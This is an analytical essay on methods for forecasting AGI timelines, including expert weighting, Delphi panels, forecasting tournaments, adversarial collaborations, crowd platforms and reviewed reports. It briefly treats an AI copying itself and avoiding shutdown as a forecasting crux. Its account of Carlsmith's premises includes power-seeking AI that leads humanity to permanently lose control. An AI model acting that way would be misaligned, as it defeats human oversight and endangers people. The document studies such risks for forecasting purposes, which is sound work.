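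The main benefit of performance weighting is narrower ranges. On the questions set aside, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Cooke and colleagues consider this a small loss in exchange for more informative forecasts, which is reasonable if the user wants a best estimate. A government that wants to know how early AGI could plausibly arrive might prefer the wider, better calibrated forecast.

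The score still multiplies calibration by information, as the method itself does, so simple prediction errors are a useful additional check. Taking the median of the performance-weighted forecast reduced these errors by 58% compared with averaging the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights reduced them by 29%, so an organiser who finds calibration questions too hard to write can still get half of the improvement.

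The weights can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of splitting the questions. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on the split. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of the nine participants, both surgical residents, got 93% of the weight, and the panel's estimates of the risk of death fell in every case it considered. The residents may have been the best judges, but 14 questions are weak grounds for nearly ignoring the other seven people. Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

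On balance, the evidence supports performance weighting as a general policy better than it supports the weights in any one study. Cooke and colleagues make a similar point about their cross-validation. Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed the method.

### Choosing test questions for AI timelines

According to Colson and Cooke, an ideal subject for expert judgment is the toxicity of a new substance in humans. Nobody can ethically measure it, but toxicologists have measurements from other organisms, which can also provide calibration questions. AGI has no close analogues that could provide similar data. Colson and Cooke also cite the view that nobody may have predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. The timing of AGI will depend partly on what investors and governments choose to do.

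Questions about the past are a poor test, because experts who follow AI closely already know the answers. Asking how fast METR's time horizon grew in 2025 would mostly test their memory. A better test is to ask them to predict something nobody knows yet, such as a benchmark score next December, and wait for the result. Even then, as with any short-term record, accuracy may not carry over to forecasts about AGI.

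AI benchmarks also tend to rise together. One unexpectedly strong model could push ten scores above an expert's ranges in the same week, and Cooke's formula would count ten separate failures when there was closer to one. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions, but correcting the score doesn't add evidence about the expert's accuracy. To get more evidence, the organiser would need to ask about different things, such as chip production, research spending and business adoption. The choice of questions would then affect which experts get more weight, since hardware specialists would presumably do better on chips and economists on adoption.

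The method seems more promising for the parameters of a timeline argument than for its final date. One panel could estimate next year's growth in computing power, with calibration questions about chips, and another could estimate how fast firms adopt new software. An analyst would still have to combine the answers into a date, and no calibration question would test that step.

### A Delphi study and three rounds of interviews about AI

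A 2025 review cited by Sarma and colleagues covers 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI, in fields including health care and manufacturing. Some recent Delphi studies are large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, and 79% of them finished, but it asked about the severity of harms over five years rather than arrival dates.

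In *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi method to ask how people should forecast AI. (Zhang and colleagues' survey is a different paper with a similar title.) They invited 32 specialists in economics, technological forecasting and related fields, and 15 answered four open questions about which problems and methods deserved priority. The organisers merged the answers into lists and invited anonymous comments. Twelve of the 15 then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

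Combinations of statistical and judgmental methods received the highest importance rating, 4.52. Participants also gave high ratings to choosing clear forecasting targets (4.29), in-depth analysis of specific questions (4.19) and extrapolation of trends (4.07). They rated Delphi itself at 3.69, prediction markets at 3.18 and forecasting tournaments at 2.99. The low ratings for markets and tournaments are a little surprising, because a third of the participants had worked on building forecasting platforms.

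These rankings are weak evidence. People could skip items, so seven rated Delphi and eight rated tournaments. A gap of 0.7 between such small groups could easily be chance. The paper gives the number who rated the winning category as six in one place, five in another and two in a third. The study also used little of what makes Delphi useful, since the discussion stage drew only two minor comments and nobody revised a rating after seeing the others'. The rankings show what a small group of interested people thought in about 2020, before they had much experience using any of these methods on AI.

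Interviews let experts explain their answers more fully. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers how much of their own work AI would automate within five years. Two expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description, which could cover half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. One of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic.

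Yet all eight expected automation to come mainly through engineering work such as coding and debugging. They disagreed about when AI would be good enough at it. Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect. Six thought that an AI able to do these tasks unaided would automate a substantial share of their hours, and six doubted that AI would be able to do them soon. These answers are more useful than eight dates because they identify a test result that should change most of the forecasts. The doubts concerned models of the GPT-4 generation, so the interviews are now mainly a record of the obstacles researchers saw in 2024. For example, one researcher worried that when an agent reported a failed experiment, nobody could tell whether the idea was bad or the agent had made a mistake.

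Forethought, another research organisation, published a smaller set of interviews in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is the largest successor. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, from coding assistants to systems that do AI research themselves. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought the path was clear, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought having the ideas would be harder to automate. The interviewers also often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, which timeline surveys rarely include.

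The results depend on a few people's judgment about what the participants meant. Field alone developed the categories, and the team used the AI model Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. Nobody measured how often a second person would have sorted them the same way. The sample came partly from the interviewers' contacts and participants' recommendations, so it can't show how common each view is.

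### Two ways to average probabilities

Once experts have given their final answers, someone has to combine them. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is about 20%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). The odds here are 1/99, 1/9 and 1, and the cube root of their product is about 0.104, which is a probability of about 9%.

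| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20% | 2% |

The second row replaces the most sceptical expert with someone far more sceptical. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, because most of it comes from the expert who said 50%. The geometric mean falls by three-quarters, because it treats the difference between 1% and 0.01% as a big disagreement. That is right if the expert has good reason to be that sure, but people often say 0.01% when they just mean "no".

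The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one expert has the correct model of AI progress and we don't know which. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, and the overall probability is (1% + 10% + 50%)/3. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this approach when we don't know which expert to trust. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has already weighed the others' arguments and given an all-things-considered view. Its supporters also point to forecasting data in which it did better.

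For timelines the first situation seems more common. Someone who thinks current methods will scale to AGI and someone who thinks they can't are using incompatible models, so the arithmetic mean is probably the better default. The geometric mean has another drawback for dates. If an analyst uses it to pool the chance of arrival before 2030 and the chance of arrival in the 2030s separately, the two results generally won't add up to the pooled chance of arrival before 2040. With either average, it makes sense to publish the individual answers as well.

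### Experts who share their sources

Neither average accounts for whether the experts relied on the same evidence. Suppose everyone starts with a 10% chance that some AI milestone will arrive by 2030. Each of four experts then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't. This doubles the odds from 1/9 to 2/9, so each expert says 18%. If the four saw independent pieces of evidence, someone who knew all of it should double the odds four times, to 16/9, and say 64%. If all four had read the same METR chart, the right answer would still be 18%. Both averages are 18% either way, so the analyst needs to know where the evidence came from.

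Shared sources also make a panel look more reliable than it is. If the errors of *n* equally good experts have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, averaging their answers reduces the error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts would. With 25 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 25/13, or about two.

The interviews by Field and colleagues show why experts' opinions may not be independent. Several participants mentioned the growth in the length of tasks AI can do, often citing METR. Researchers at the leading companies said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and participants generally reported that their colleagues thought as they did. People who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies. Agreement among seven company researchers that the path is clear should therefore count for more than one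 such opinion, because some will have seen evidence of their own, but for much less than seven independent opinions.

Cooke's weights don't solve this, because the method scores each expert separately. If two well-calibrated experts rely on the same chart, both get high weights and the chart counts twice. Delphi and IDEA can make the problem worse, since everyone has read the same summary by the final round. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores running a panel with language models. If a single model plays every expert, the problem is extreme, because all of the answers draw on the same training data.

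Organisers can at least keep the first-round estimates, which experts make before they see anyone else's, and ask each expert which evidence influenced them most. If most of a panel names the METR chart, examining the chart would be better than recruiting ten more experts who have read it.

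## Tournaments and debates between experts who disagree

Members of a Delphi panel can ignore each other's reasons without penalty, whereas a persuasion tournament pays participants to change each other's minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people chosen because they disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute has used both tournaments and adversarial collaborations to study AI. These projects focused mainly on the risk of human extinction, but tournament participants also forecast when AGI would arrive.

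### Four months of paid argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. About 40% of the experts worked on AI, and the rest on nuclear, biological, climate or general catastrophic risks. The organisers offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy.

Participants first answered alone. They then argued in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read another team's summary of its reasoning. Everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

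A prize for accuracy is no use on a question about 2100, because nobody would collect it for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), a review of the tournament's results, reports that the organisers instead offered money for accuracy on nearer events, for arguments that persuaded others, and for correctly guessing what other people would forecast.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. For example, two panels that can't communicate might each earn money by predicting the other's median date for AGI. If both panels consist of careful forecasters, each should probably expect the other to conclude whatever careful reasoning supports, so each has a reason to reason carefully. In a randomised experiment, forecasts made this way were about as accurate as forecasts made for an ordinary Brier score, but accuracy could only be measured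 on questions whose answers could be checked. On AGI, two panels could also earn the money by both naming a well-known date, even if most of their members privately doubted it.

### The forecasts for AGI

One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is known for his work on superintelligence, would say by a given year that AGI exists. Another asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023):

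| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Advanced AI, median year | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

If the probabilities rise in a straight line between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters reach 50% on the Bostrom question in about 2077 and the experts in about 2056. The gap is around 20 years on that question and 14 on the other. These gaps overstate the disagreement, because each group's range for advanced AI easily includes the other's median. The samples were also small. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, but at most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and only five of those specialised in AI.

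A survey after the tournament gives reason to doubt how firmly anyone held these views. The median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The same straight-line calculation would put the Bostrom question at about 42% by then. The difference may be due to the different definitions, the much larger number of people who answered the survey, or the survey's lack of rewards.

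Another pair of forecasts in the survey is inconsistent. Respondents estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and separately the chance of such a year by 2100. The chance by 2100 must be at least as high, yet the AI experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The superforecasters' medians had the same problem on a smaller scale, at 3.8% and 3%. Each group had the same number of respondents on both questions, so the phrase "transformative AI" probably raised people's estimates, and many of them probably didn't notice that both questions were about the same kind of year.

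Skilled forecasters outside the tournament also disagreed with the superforecasters. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Its test for AGI was different (fooling judges when compared with a top-5% human who can consult experts), but such a demanding test can hardly explain a forecast 30 times as high as the superforecasters'. Forecasters with good records on short-term questions evidently don't all share the same view of AGI.

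### Possible reasons for the lack of agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side's risk estimates towards the other's. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% for the experts. The gaps in AGI dates shown in the table also remained after discussion.

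One possible reason is that people barely engaged with each other. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought 59 questions spread people's efforts to persuade each other too thinly. The organisers asked him to focus on at least 15 and encouraged him to look at more, but he would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes. By the time experts and superforecasters met in mixed teams, they had been forecasting for months and many were tired. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

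The arguments may also have been poor. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he dealt with. Many of his fellow superforecasters thought recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and he admits he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed. His one clear success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, and the person began to think the problem might be solvable. The tournament was supposed to work this way, but in this case it took a specific objection and someone who knew the answer to it.

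ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out soon afterwards and provided better evidence. If weak evidence had been the main problem, forecasts should have changed. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, and most did not want to change their answers. But the group was small, and the follow-up was about risk. A superforecaster could accept that AGI was closer and still think it harmless. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1%.

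Different starting points probably explain more of the disagreement about dates. According to one team's summary of its discussion, members with short timelines projected recent trends forward, while the others took a longer view that included some 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI. Both are sensible ways to begin a forecast, and new evidence doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them. For example, the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2050 was 20.5%, and the experts' was 45.5%. If both groups saw a result that was twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't, correct reasoning would raise those figures to 34% and 63%, widening the gap from 25 points to 29.

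Experts who disagree should move closer together when one side learns of evidence that only the other had, including the fact that intelligent people on the other side disagree. Karger and colleagues therefore find it puzzling that the participants converged so little, if they were ideal reasoners. Their explanation is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weak support for the explanation, since someone could honestly expect AI to be harmless until it becomes much more capable. The same participants also overestimated how worried others were, which is stronger support because they had a financial incentive to learn what others thought.

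Some of the disagreement about dates also comes from ordinary premises that can be checked. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* takes a model built by Epoch AI and enters each group's forecasts of algorithmic progress and of spending on training. The superforecasters' numbers give transformative AI in 2065 and the experts' in 2052. That 13-year gap is close to the 14 years between their direct forecasts for advanced AI. The match may be partly luck, as the targets differ. But both groups expected spending to grow by less than 20% a year, and Epoch's default range began at 34%, which led to 2036. A debate about spending could have been more productive than a debate about AGI, and a few years of data would have settled it. (The tournament's near-term questions have since shown that both groups, and superforecasters especially, underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting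 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*)

### Two camps and one subject

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project was harder to fault for lack of engagement. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 22 people spent weeks on a single question, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for a million years. The organisers chose participants for their opposing views. The "concerned" camp consisted entirely of specialists, and the "sceptical" camp mainly of superforecasters.

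The sceptics spent an average of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. Members of each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. Yet both camps finished close to where they had started, with medians of 20% for the concerned and 0.12% for the sceptics. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the study.

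Participants also looked for short-term cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned would become less worried if it did not, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

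This crux also shows that the two camps accepted different kinds of evidence. The concerned gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments in general but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them. More discussion won't help much with this disagreement, since one side keeps giving the kind of reasons the other discounts. I think this is the most convincing explanation for why the camps didn't converge on risk, although the study can't separate it from their other differences. For example, almost all the sceptics were generalists, while the concerned were all specialists, often from a community that had worried about AI for years.

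The estimates themselves combine a date with beliefs about whether AI would want to harm people, whether it could, and how society would respond, so they don't apply to timelines. The camps disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans, but that was only one source of the gap between their estimates. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

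A debate about dates should also be easier to settle. Odds have to double almost eight times to get from a sceptic's 0.12% to 20%, but less than twice to get from the tournament superforecasters' 20.5% for AGI by 2050 to the experts' 45.5%. Many premises of timeline arguments, such as the growth of time horizons, can also be checked within a couple of years. Distrust of long theoretical arguments probably carries over to this debate, particularly to the claim that AI will automate AI research and then improve very quickly. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more useful to policymakers than consensus, because they need to know whether experts differ about facts, models or values. Policymakers could learn this from an adversarial collaboration on dates, provided that each camp included both specialists and generalists.

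### Finding and ranking cruxes

People are often bad at saying what would change their minds, and tend to name dramatic but very unlikely events. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a procedure for getting better answers. A conditional tree starts with an "ultimate question", such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. The interviewer asks for a probability, then for an event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The tree then splits into one branch where the event happens and one where it doesn't, each with a new probability for the ultimate question. The interviewer can ask for further events on either branch.

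Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI systems become able to complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. Whether this happens by the end of 2028 would make a good first split. The numbers below are invented.

| | Chance of the event | AGI by 2035, now | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 40% | 68% | 28% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 10% | 37% | 7% |
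| Gap in points | | 30 | 31 | 21 |

The branches have to average out to the present estimate. For the optimist, 0.3 × 68% + 0.7 × 28% = 40%. If they don't, the expert has made a mistake and should revise one of the numbers. It also follows that nobody can expect to move in a particular direction. The optimist has a 30% chance of going up by 28 points and a 70% chance of going down by 12, which cancel exactly. What we can calculate is how far the optimist should expect to move either way:

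0.3 × 28 + 0.7 × 12 = 16.8 points.

The sceptic should expect to move by 0.1 × 27 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.4 points, so the same question is about three times as informative for the optimist.

The value of information depends on this expected movement. A question about a dramatic event has little value if the event is very unlikely. Suppose the optimist would go to 95% on learning that a company had secretly built AGI, but gives this a 1% chance, so the expected movement is only about one point. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, the published data and code from its project on risk, includes a simpler case. Someone with a 3% estimate of doom gives a deadly cyberattack a 15% chance but would stay at 3% if it happened, so the question has no value for that person.

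McCaslin and colleagues report a question's value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question. One way to compute this percentage is with the Brier score. The optimist's forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Knowing whether the event happened would reduce that score to about 0.206, and knowing the final answer would reduce it to zero, so the question provides 14% of the maximum value.

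A question can be informative for both people without bringing them together. In the table, the gap hardly changes if the event happens, because both people's estimates rise by almost the same amount. If it doesn't happen, the gap falls from 30 points to 21. The expected gap is 22 to 24 points, depending on whose probabilities are used to weight the two outcomes, so the question should close about a quarter of the disagreement. A funder who wants a better estimate should choose questions by how far they would move its own view, while a debate organiser should choose them by how much of the gap they would close.

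McCaslin's team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about AI-caused extinction by 2100 and turned the events they named into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would affect their own views on that risk. The team compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The platform questions were a fairly weak benchmark, since nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. The exact multiple is also unreliable because it is based on eight people's quick guesses about tiny probabilities.

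The highest-scoring new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, reached 6.3% of the maximum score. A platform question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence reached 0.14%, which means these superforecasters would hardly change their estimate of extinction if they learned that human-level AI had arrived. A funder that commissions a better AGI forecast to settle an argument about risk with people like these could be wasting its money, though the forecast might still be useful for other decisions.

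The procedure takes a lot of work, and the team recommends turning only one or two events per interview into questions. It also assumes that people can predict their own reactions. Someone who says today that an event would raise their estimate from 10% to 37% may later find reasons why it didn't count. The team suggests checking this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. A collaboration about timelines could check much sooner by choosing questions that resolve within a year.

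### What crowd platforms add

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast and revise their forecast at any time. It publishes a running median that gives more weight to recent answers, so it updates much faster than a survey or a tournament. The median can change within days of a new model's release, while the latest AI Impacts results were almost two years old when they came out. Participants also see each other's comments and keep a public record.

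Its two best-known AGI questions have moved very differently. Hadshar recorded both on the day the tournament closed, and Metaculus's own list of questions shows where they stood on 26 July 2026:

| Question | Median, 31 October 2022 | Median, 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | 2028 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | 2040 | October 2032 |

Over nearly four years of rapid progress, the forecast date for the harder target moved about eight years closer, while the date for the easier one, weakly general AI, stayed where it was. This is probably because of the criteria for weakly general AI. A single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. It must also do well on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and explore all of the video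 game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited play. A company with a very capable model has little reason to arrange all this, so the forecast may now depend more on when someone runs the tests than on what AI can do.

The question about the first general AI system adds a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, along with harder tests of knowledge and programming. Neither question requires the system to hold down a job or finish a long project, and neither limits what it may cost to run. The definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel requires that running the system cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel's median expert, assuming AGI arrives this century, gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Metaculus users give a 50% chance that the first general AI system comes by 2032. Part of this difference comes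 from the definitions rather than from disagreement about the speed of AI, because a system could pass every Metaculus test and still be too expensive or unreliable to meet the panel's standard.

The makeup of the Metaculus crowd is another source of uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten points out that the site is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk. People also join and leave, so a median can move even if nobody changes their mind. And Metaculus forecasts are not independent of the other methods. One tournament team supported its forecast by citing Metaculus, Ajeya Cotra's revised estimate and the AI Impacts survey, while another member argued that the Metaculus community had a good record and deserved some deference. If Metaculus users also rely on the tournament's forecasts, each forecast partly repeats the other.

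Comparing questions with different criteria avoids some of these problems. In *Forecasting AGI*, Ånestrand (2025) collected all the Metaculus and prediction-market questions on AGI timelines that he could find, so that readers could compare them. Suppose the same forecasters answer two questions that are identical except that one requires robotics, and their median for that one is three years later. The difference is a direct estimate of how much time they think the robotics requirement adds, and people who disagree with it can debate progress in robotics rather than AGI as a whole.

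## Expert review, red-teaming and prizes for written arguments

Open Philanthropy tried something closer to academic publishing than to surveys, panels and tournaments, which collect short answers from many people. A staff member wrote out one argument at length, and outside specialists looked for mistakes in it. Karnofsky writes in *AI Timelines*, a 2021 summary of the evidence, that he and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists but couldn't state their case precisely enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting it. The long reports gave critics a fixed written argument to check.

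### Who reviewed what

| Report | Subject | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | The cost of training an AI model that can do the hardest human work | Machine learning researchers; reviews published |
| Brain computation | How much computing power matches a human brain | Neuroscientists; no published reviews, but notes from over 20 conversations |
| Semi-informative priors | The chance of AGI, judged only from how long and how hard people have tried | Academics who study probability and uncertainty; reviews published |
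| Explosive growth | Whether the world economy could grow by over 30% a year by 2100 | Economists; reviews published |
| Human trajectory | A projection of past economic growth | None, though much of it reappears in the explosive growth report |
| Past AI forecasts | Whether earlier predictions about AI were hype | None |

Cotra also opened her draft on biological anchors to anyone who wanted to comment. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to share the draft's main charts on social media because the numbers were still changing and did not yet represent an institutional view.

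Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of the report on semi-informative priors to summarise the argument, which shows whether they had understood it, and to say what was missing, whether a different probability would be more appropriate, and whether anything needed fixing before publication. It also listed the main claims so that reviewers could mark the ones they rejected. The author's replies appeared with the reviews. Open Philanthropy wanted the report and also chose its reviewers, which differs from review at a journal.

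These investigations generally took over a year, with a time-consuming "last mile" of expert review, as someone who had watched the process recalled in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Another commenter had helped build the model for a later report on how fast AI might improve once it speeds up AI research, and said that a working version existed by December 2021. The author then spent about a year adding features, answering feedback and checking the results, and the report came out two months after ChatGPT. Reviewers could spend far less time. One economist spent about seven hours on the explosive growth report, including background reading, which is short for an argument of that size, even if it is a lot to ask of an unpaid reader.

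### What the reviewers objected to

The most useful objections were often about how an estimate would be used. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson estimated the chance of AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. The draft sent to reviewers put the chance by 2036 between 1% and 17%, with a central estimate of about 7%. One reviewer thought 7% was as reasonable as any other single estimate, but objected to giving a single estimate at all. We would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin we know is fair and for a coin we know nothing about, but a decision-maker may want to treat the two coins differently. The reviewer recommended keeping several probabilities, each with a weight, and choosing the action that minimises weighted regret, where regret is the loss from not having chosen the best action.

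Davidson's reply shows with a toy example why this could matter to a funder. The numbers are the value of each outcome:

| Funder's choice | If AGI comes early | If AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for safety research | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the money | 1 | 1 |

The funder gives equal weight to five views, four of them certain that AGI will come late and one certain that it will come early. Paying for research has an expected value of 3/5, compared with 1 for keeping the money, so a funder who maximises expected value keeps it. But the worst regret from keeping the money is 3 − 1 = 2, if AGI comes early, and the worst regret from paying is 1 − 0 = 1, if it comes late, so a funder with the same evidence about timelines who follows the reviewer's rule pays. Davidson agreed that the point was interesting but left it for later work, because it would have required modelling the funder's options as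 well as the date of AGI.

Some other reviewers of the same report disliked the precision of its final figure of 7.3%. Others thought that such a simple model was least reliable for early dates, which were its main output.

The economists disagreed more directly with Davidson's other report, on explosive growth. Davidson had argued that growth had already risen about tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise to 30% has some precedent. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, Jones praised the report's balance and clarity but found 30% growth "very unlikely". He noted that the tenfold figure depends on a very uncertain starting rate. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. He also estimated that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about 1,000 times richer (exact compounding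 gives about 700), whereas all of history has raised American incomes to only about 100 times the level needed to survive.

His main argument was about bottlenecks. In 2018 one farmer with a combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, but farming has shrunk to a couple of percent of the economy because food became cheap. If AI makes some things nearly free, spending moves to whatever AI can't improve, and those things limit growth. For example, self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

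Davidson conceded that the size of the ratio was a weak argument. He replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth in the same way, and that some people already consume $1 million a year. Raising the whole world from about $10,000 to that level would take 18 years at 30% growth and wouldn't require many new kinds of product. This reply works well against the claim that such growth is inconceivable, but less well against the objection about bottlenecks, because rich people spend a lot on other people's labour.

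A second economist put the chance of explosive growth in productivity at perhaps 20%, but the chance of explosive growth in output at about 0%, because people who became that productive might choose to work 15 hours a week. A third economist thought a few decades of explosive growth were conceivable.

Karnofsky acknowledged significant disagreements in the reviews, but wrote that none seemed to show a report contradicting a clear expert consensus. That is a weak test, because he also says that no field of experts on these questions exists, so there was hardly a consensus to contradict. A critic who went through the reviews in 2022 argued that anyone who accepted the negative ones would not base decisions on the reports. Davidson thought this made the reviews sound harsher than they were. He valued them for showing that the reports had not missed some huge consideration, even where experts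 still disagreed. The reviews do support this more modest claim. Nobody had asked the reviewers to work out probabilities that they and the author could both accept, and the reviews didn't produce any.

### A probability for each premise

Open Philanthropy used a more structured form of review for Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. As Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, explains, the organisation then collected reviews from philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others, and a table sets out each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. The first premise is a timeline forecast. These are Carlsmith's original numbers:

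| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% | 14% |
| This goes on until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 5.4% |
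| Losing control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

With this layout, a reviewer can disagree with one premise and see how the overall probability changes. Someone who expects capable AI sooner and raises the first premise to 85% gets 6.7%, which is hardly different from the original estimate. Someone who doubles the third and fifth premises to 80% gets about 21%. If these two people care about the risk, a long debate about timelines would mostly waste their time, which they could not have learned by comparing only their overall probabilities.

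The main objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make the final estimate too low. People are usually reluctant to say 95%, so they lower each probability a little. Six premises at 90% give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%, so taking ten points off each premise roughly halves the result. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and says Carlsmith's report is an example of it.

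People also tend to forget that each probability should assume the earlier premises are true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI agents will keep improving at the present rate until 2030, and a 50% chance that they will be able to manage messy real projects by then. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of both. But if agents do keep improving at that rate, the chance that they can manage such projects may be more like 80%, which would make the chance of both 40%.

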